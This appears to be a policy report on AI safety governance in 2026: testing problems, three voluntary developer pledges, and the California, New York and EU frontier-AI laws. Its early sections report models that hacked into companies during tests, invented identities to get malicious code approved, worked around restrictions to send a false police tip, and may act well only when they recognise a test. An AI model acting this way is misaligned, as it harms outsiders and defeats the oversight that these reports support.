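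Test awareness also undermines some results more than others. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Evidence of restraint is less reliable, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. A regulator could reasonably accept a test as proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but require more evidence before accepting that the model is safe.

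### When testing causes the harm

In the summer of 2026, several tests harmed or threatened uninvolved people. One led to OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, and Meta had a similar case. Rozen reported that Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved also took place that month. AISI had given the model live internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

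The model may have attacked because it took the scenario for a simulation. AISI tested this explanation by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed what it was told, though when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave in a real case.

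On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases, from its own evaluations and internal use, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

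The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Many customers use these models on the open web, and an agent that behaves well on a copy of ten websites may behave differently on the real ones. Copies also tend to look artificial, with dead links or no recent news, which gives the model another cue that it is being tested. Testers could use recorded web pages, let an agent read live sites without submitting anything, or have a person approve each action that reaches an outsider. Full isolation still seems the only defensible choice for the most dangerous tests, in which safeguards are off and the model is told to attack. The Hugging Face case showed that the isolation also needs to be tested.

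Neither NIST's summary of CAISI's agreements nor the June order specifies who must monitor a test, who must warn an outsider if it escapes, or who pays for the damage. Hugging Face spent days responding to an attack without knowing where it came from. Any testing agreement could easily include a duty to warn the victim within a fixed number of hours, even if the parties could not agree on a single benchmark.

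## The White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Governments asked for new pledges soon after AI tests harmed outsiders in the summer of 2026. Between 29 September and 4 December, frontier developers signed three: an accord at the White House, which is the only one with deadlines; the Paris Call, at a meeting hosted by the French president; and the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a gathering called by King Charles III.

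### How the accord came about

The White House accord began as a draft by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft, which Huang helped gather support for. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The people who would have to keep the commitments largely wrote them, and the process took about a week.

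President Trump hosted the executives for lunch on 29 September and posted the accord on Truth Social that night. It fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX.

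The document goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, which Trump signed the same day, to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, not only future systems that surpass human intelligence.

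Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and neither appears to have publicly explained why. Microsoft signed both later pledges, so it is unlikely to object to voluntary commitments in general. The missing signatures leave a practical gap because both companies build their own models and also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, where the cloud company may do part of the monitoring.

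### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
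2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes identified problems.

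Banks and large listed companies organise risk management in much the same way. The people who run an activity control its risks, separate staff check them, an outsider checks both, and all three report to the directors. Each layer should catch a different kind of failure. For example, Anthropic had biological classifiers but did not notice that they were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, which is the kind of failure that the separate staff in the second layer should catch.

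The fourth layer matters when managers are in a hurry. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Duball, company emails seen by the newspaper show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If a board committee hears directly from the control teams, they can raise such warnings without going through executives who want to move quickly, though the directors still decide whether to act.

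The other three layers depend on what the first one covers. If a company never builds a control for some danger, its internal team, auditor and board can all truthfully report that the existing controls work. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, but none of the four layers mentions children, so a company could complete every step without anyone examining how its chatbot talks to a suicidal 14-year-old.

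The accord's promise to fix identified problems goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies agreed to test for dangers but not to act on what they found. The accord is weaker in one respect than the 2024 Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The accord sets no such limit, so a company could find a serious fault, release the model, and fix the fault later.

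Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had adopted several of the accord's practices before they signed. OpenAI's board, for instance, had set up a safety committee in 2024. The external audit is probably the largest change, since outside checks on frontier developers have mostly been tests of particular models.

Trump expected the rival companies to help enforce the accord. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices, but meetings don't give Google's engineers access to OpenAI's monitoring logs. OpenAI and Anthropic needed a separate arrangement to run safety tests on each other's models in 2025.

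### The Super Intelligence Force

Within a week of the lunch, Trump announced a task force to oversee AI policy. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs.

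The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", but again not on child safety.

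Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. New laws or rules were not discussed at the meeting.

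The task force had already made its first demand of AI companies, telling them to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. It made the demand after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

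The demand addresses a failure that has already occurred. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false murder tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Hugging Face first learned from its own investigation that an AI agent had attacked it. But companies need to know what counts as late and which events they must report. People constantly try to jailbreak popular chatbots, so if companies had to report every successful attempt, the few serious cases could be hard to find. Limiting the requirement to "serious" cases would let each company decide which ones qualify.

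A report to the government also does not warn the victim, so a reporting system could require the developer to notify both at once.

It is also unclear what the task force would do to a company that did not report an incident, since it has created no rule that the company would be breaking. Still, the administration can hurt a developer without such a rule, as it showed in June when its restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models. A company may well report an incident to avoid similar treatment, but it would be responding to the government's power rather than to the accord.

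Some members of Congress want the task force to do more than collect reports. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* quotes their complaint that the country lacks "a coordinated national strategy".

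### The deadlines of 3 December

The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the task force, the White House published five commitments with deadlines, which Stan lists.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
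| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors for a first review of compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord much easier to check, but their order is odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the standards for their controls. In December an auditor can study the company and plan the work, but it can't judge whether the controls are good enough until the standards are set.

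The last promise is also weaker than the others, because a company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise. The roadmap requires each company to announce when it will have technical controls, but that date may be long after December. The White House also set no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committees may have only the company's own account to rely on in their first reviews.

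LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding, whereas Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. Both may be right in a sense, because the companies have agreed to firm dates, but LaCasse acknowledges that nobody knows what would happen if a company missed one.

### What an audit needs

"Audit" can mean anything from a short visit to a year of inspection. The most developed model is in finance, where auditors examine a company's accounts and, at larger listed companies in the United States, also the internal controls meant to keep those accounts accurate. Examining controls is close to what the accord describes. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* defines the aim of such controls as reasonable assurance, which falls short of a guarantee. Similarly, an AI audit could not guarantee that a model will never help an attacker, but it could establish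 whether the company's safeguards are well designed and whether they operate in practice.

An auditor needs a standard to judge against. In finance, companies and auditors commonly use a published framework called COSO, so investors know roughly what "effective" controls are. Without a common standard, a developer can write an easy one for itself and pass. One candidate is AIUC-1, a framework for AI audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025. Deutscher reports that several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 firms contributed to it. Those executives mostly buy AI, and they may worry more about leaked customer data than about pathogens.

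The auditor needs access to logs, internal models and incident records, and must be able to question staff. It must also choose what to examine. Suppose a developer's classifiers are off for 1% of its customer accounts. An auditor who checks 60 accounts at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 raises the chance to about 95%. These odds hold only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If the company's list leaves out its contractors, the auditor could check every account on it and never find the kind of gap that Anthropic disclosed in August.

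An auditor who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor earned more from consulting for it than from auditing it. American law now restricts such consulting, makes a board committee responsible for hiring the auditor, and requires a separate public body to inspect auditors. AI auditing has no equivalent body, and the organisations that know frontier models best usually depend on developers for access.

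A financial auditor's conclusion appears in a standard form in the company's annual report, where shareholders can read it. If the auditor finds a serious enough weakness in the company's controls, it has to declare them ineffective. An auditor of an AI developer could publish its conclusion in the same way and keep the details of a biological test or a security flaw confidential.

The accord covers these elements unevenly. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher reports any promise about what an auditor may see or what the public will learn.

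| Element | What the accord supplies |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A list of risks to control; each company sets its own minimum standards while the signatories work on shared ones |
| Access | No stated right to logs, models or staff |
| Independence | The auditor must be external and independent, but the company chooses it |
| Published opinion | Reports go to a board committee, with no promise to publish them |

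The phrase "auditor or evaluator" creates another loophole. An evaluator may be a firm that tests models for hacking skills, which is useful but does not show whether the company's monitoring was running on a given day. The accord asks for an assessment of the controls, so testing the model alone should not count, but the December commitment is only to hire an auditor.

Companies under investigation sometimes accept a compliance monitor, a stricter kind of outside reviewer. Governance Authority's *Independent Compliance Monitor* explains that a monitor often comes with a settlement between a company and an enforcement agency, and assesses whether the company is keeping to its terms. Those terms are legally binding, and the agency can act on the monitor's findings. A company can also hire a monitor voluntarily to test its controls before anything goes wrong, and the accord's auditors will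 be much closer to this second kind.

### Reactions to the accord

Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. The best argument for its modest wording is that a strict text signed by two developers may do less good than a weaker one that covers all their main rivals. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this weaker text, while xAI, which missed two deadlines for its Seoul framework, did.

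The other signatories differed in tone. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei, who had been the most vocal advocate of slower frontier model development, spoke of "very real risks" and said ways of dealing with them were still under discussion. Anthropic and Nvidia signed the same document, but their chief executives evidently disagree about how much more the industry needs to do.

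The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gave the accord qualified support. In the institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) writes that the document is "in many ways a positive step" and shows a path towards a self-regulation standard, though other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The case for industry standards is that companies can revise them as fast as the technology changes. Johnson similarly said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force. Rapid change is a good reason to keep the details of a hacking test out of a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving out an audit requirement, since someone will still need to check a company's safeguards as its models change.

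Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who called for liability and regulation instead, blamed the race between developers for their unsafe decisions and said that the American people bear the costs. Economists call such costs an externality. A developer pays for delays and audits, but outsiders pay for much of the damage when a model breaks into their systems. Liability would change the developer's incentives in a way that a pledge does not, by making the developer pay for that damage.

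Lawsuits have begun to test this idea. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought the class action over the Hugging Face breach against OpenAI in a California court. Duball reports that they base it on a state law against computer fraud and argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, a signatory, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

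Liability also has limits. Courts usually act after the damage is done, victims may never discover whose model was responsible, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability may also make the accord's audits less useful. Plaintiffs can often demand a company's internal documents, so a frank audit report could become evidence against the company that ordered it. A developer facing several lawsuits therefore has a reason to ask its auditor for a narrow review and a short report. A law could reduce this problem by setting the scope of the audit rather than leaving it to the company.

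Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also wants legislation. In an open letter to Congress in early December, he proposed a seven-point framework that included child safety, mandatory safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers. According to Mascellino, the accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures regardless. The dispute is therefore more about whether companies will maintain the four layers when an audit goes badly and nobody can make them publish the results than about the layers themselves.

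### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Dutch government published the same text under the name Paris Declaration, and it includes the promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories agree in the preamble to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". OpenAI and Anthropic thus endorsed regulation more plainly in Paris than they had at the White House six weeks earlier.

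The text contains three strategic commitments. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers agree to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will build it on existing frameworks and support it with shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with new models. Macron's summary of the day's priorities also included better sharing of alerts about serious incidents and more responsibility for the companies that develop models.

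A common framework would make companies' results easier to compare, but companies could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Mistral AI could get the same result when testing how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, and one could release its model while the other withheld it. The signatories set no common risk limits and no deadline for creating the framework.

Macron said the participants had committed to evaluating the most advanced models independently and publicly, but the "where appropriate" clause makes the actual commitment weaker. The children's charter signed the next day also fell short of the certification he had announced.

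The promise to share incident alerts is more practical. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed less than four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible, and a company can't share an alert about something it hasn't noticed. The promise works only if companies also have good internal monitoring, which is the first layer of the White House accord.

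The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting models down. These make sense for a model that runs on its developer's own servers but are much less effective for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, have released open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts many such models.

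*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten company signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. The research groups that support the text include LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

Google, Meta, China and Britain did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The two governments whose institutes test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release are therefore not part of the effort to build a common evaluation framework. The institutes could still contribute their methods, but nobody has promised that they will.

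CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, which is hard to dispute because the text sets no deadlines or shared limits. Google and Meta did not sign even this mild version, so the organisers gave up precision without getting all the leading developers, though defenders could argue that stricter terms would have driven more signatories away. Another weakness is that Mistral AI could sign without first explaining why it still lacked the safety framework it had promised, more than a year after its Seoul deadline.

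### The Dumfries House Principles

The third pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, began with King Charles III inviting AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. About two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The king acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process. LaCasse reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories.

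The ten principles are broader than the other two pledges. Their main goals are to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people. Developers agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the emphasis on control, saying that companies should build AI as a tool for science and progress, not an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity".

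LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, a breach would be very hard to prove, because the promise that models will be honest "by design" describes what a developer is trying to do. A sincere company can keep that promise however its models behave. In the summer, for example, a Claude model invented online identities to get malicious code approved, which Anthropic called severe dishonesty. A critic could say that a model capable of this is not honest by design, but Anthropic could reply that it had designed the model to be honest and that the design had failed.

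The principle of human control has more potential, because a regulator could turn it into specific requirements, such as having an operator who can stop an agent mid-task and keeping a record of who authorized it to act. The Dumfries House text does not appear to go into that detail. For now its main use may be political. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for global cooperation on AI a few days earlier, warning of a "tipping point" after which AI tools might escape human control. Burnham can now cite the companies' signatures when asking them to accept firmer terms.

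### The three texts compared

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three pledges. Google and Nvidia signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed all but the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the only leading developers to have promised both an external audit and a common framework for evaluation.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
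| Company signatories | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
| Children | Not among the named risks | Separate charter the next day | No specific promise reported |
| Cyber | Named, including hacking by the models themselves | General risk framework and incident alerts | General promise of safe models |
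| Biology | Named, together with chemical threats | General risk framework | General promise of safe models |
| Testing | Companies monitor capabilities during training and deployment | Common evaluation framework; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No specific promise reported |
| Who checks | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Outside evaluators, if the company considers them appropriate | No checker reported |
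| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; none for finishing an audit | None | None reported |

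## How voluntary pledges became law in California, New York and the EU

In Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish a safety framework and keep to it, though not all of them did. California, New York and the European Union have since made this a legal duty, so the Seoul promise now has more legal force than the later White House accord. The three jurisdictions differ mainly in how much of the duty each company may define for itself.

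### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators built it on the pledges. They wrote in the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

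SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train such a model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

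A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the developer must comply with it, a court can enforce what used to be a voluntary pledge. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months.

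A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new model. A rule like this would probably have settled the dispute over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rule exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. Google called its release experimental and might have claimed this exemption, but a chatbot open to everyone fits it poorly.

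SB 53 sets few requirements for the quality of a framework. An analysis by the California Assembly of the July 2025 version noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans. The final text has the same gap. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but does not have to hire one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

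The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It therefore does not cover cases where a chatbot harms individual teenagers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

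Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions. The amended act also dropped the ban on deployment. The main remaining duty of large developers, in the law firm Davis Polk's summary, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, as in California.

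New York does require much faster incident reports, within 72 hours. It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may be the more important difference, because if companies' frameworks prove too vague, it can try to make the duties more precise without new legislation. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027.

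### The EU code's safety chapter

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. Unlike California and New York, the EU sets no revenue threshold.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice agrees to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It must assess each covered model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul.

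The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public may get much less, because signatories need only publish summaries, and only as far as these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral AI signed the code, so if one of its models is covered, the AI Office may hold the framework that Mistral never published after Seoul.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

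For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or fine its provider. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

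| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue | All providers of such models |
| What the public sees | Framework; summary of risk assessments by release | Framework and disclosures about models | Summaries, where needed |
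| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through the AI Office |
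| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

The New York penalty is the cap given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million. In California, the same company would risk $1 million per violation, which it could easily treat as a business expense unless it committed many violations.

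### How a law can use a pledge

The lightest way to give a pledge legal force is to penalize false statements about it. Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. These rules cover blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports. A company can avoid liability by saying very little, or by showing that it made a statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time.

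California and New York go further and require a large developer to follow its own framework. This matters when a company is honest but careless. To win a deception case over a failure like Anthropic's switched-off biological classifiers, a state would have to show that the company had misled someone. Under a rule like California's or New York's, it would only have to show that the framework required the classifiers and that they were off.

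The state still has to learn of violations, and an engineer may know of problems that no outsider could, such as a monitor that has been off for weeks. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

The EU sets the duty in law and lets companies use a code to show that they meet it. The Act reserves the presumption of compliance, a stronger effect, for formal European standards, although people often say the code provides it too. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. By not signing, Meta kept its freedom to choose another method, but it must prove that the method works.

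Legislators can also write the duty itself into the statute, as the EU did when it banned nudification systems, so that a court can apply the rule whatever the company has promised. Governors have resisted this method the most. Hochul had the New York deployment ban removed, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to where people used it.

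A government can sometimes put a company's promises into a binding agreement when the company needs its approval, though few developers will ever need it. OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to clear its restructuring in 2025. The resulting agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

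### When a company rewrites its framework

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but allows it to reduce that legal duty by editing the framework. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Had SB 53 been in force, Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so it could have waited until 22 days after the release. It published them sooner, but a less open company could use the full period, and by then customers would already be using the model.

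A company can also keep its stronger promises out of the document the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but the law gave California no obvious way to object. The ban on misleading statements still applies to both documents, so Anthropic could not lawfully claim to follow a policy it had abandoned.

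Like deception law, the own-document rule gives companies a reason to use vague wording. If a framework says that staff will review every flagged account within 24 hours, a review after 30 hours is a violation, but almost nothing would violate a promise to review accounts "as appropriate".

The EU has the strongest protection so far against companies weakening their frameworks, because the AI Act's requirements still apply when they do. Signatories can set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they cannot drop biological weapons from the list of risks they assess, and the AI Office can decide that a revised framework no longer meets the Act's requirements. But the office's staff need enough expertise to argue with the companies and enough confidence to act before a release.

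New York's new office could make rules on what a framework must contain at minimum, although companies may challenge rules that go well beyond the statute. A legislature could also require developers to give notice before a change to their framework takes effect, and apply the old version to any model whose safety tests had already begun. Developers could still correct mistakes and respond to new evidence, but they could no longer relax a threshold because a finished model had crossed it.

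### Chatbots and children

California followed a similar path on chatbots and children, starting with a modest law and adding checks a year later. Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. TechInformed reports that operators must tell users they are talking to AI, have a protocol for dealing with self-harm, and remind children every three hours that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

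Operators must publish their self-harm protocol, much as frontier developers must publish a framework. The special duties towards minors apply only when an operator knows the user is a minor. A company that never tries to estimate ages could therefore have fewer duties than one that does, which is a poor incentive because protecting minors depends heavily on age prediction.

Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the session's first six months lobbying on its bills, according to figures from the group Tech Oversight California in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the final SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger". His organisation and Tech Oversight had switched their support to a rival bill, AB 1064, after changes to SB 243 that they thought conceded too much (CalMatters, 2025).

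AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. This duty to achieve a result would have been very hard to meet, since no developer can rule out every harmful reply from a language model. Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to work on another one in 2026, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly.

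Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative that would have banned companion chatbots for children in specified cases and let people sue, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It later proposed a milder one with OpenAI, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Neither initiative went ahead.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, kept that measure's yearly audits, requiring operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also assess the risks to children every year. The audit reports will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy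 Regulation* (2026) notes that every other bill in its review left enforcement to public authorities.

SB 1119 is a fairly good example of a pledge serving as a baseline, because OpenAI had publicly accepted annual audits eight months earlier. Companies that signed the Paris children's charter did not promise an outside audit, but those that run companion chatbots in California will need one. Parents will still depend on the attorney general's summary to learn what the auditors found.

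Newsom signed two related bills the same day. AB 1709 restricts addictive features on covered platforms for users under 16, and AB 226 sets stricter requirements in place of the state's earlier code on designing online services for children. There is no federal equivalent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors, but it has not become law.

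### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. It argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke both the law and the company's own framework. OpenAI denied this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

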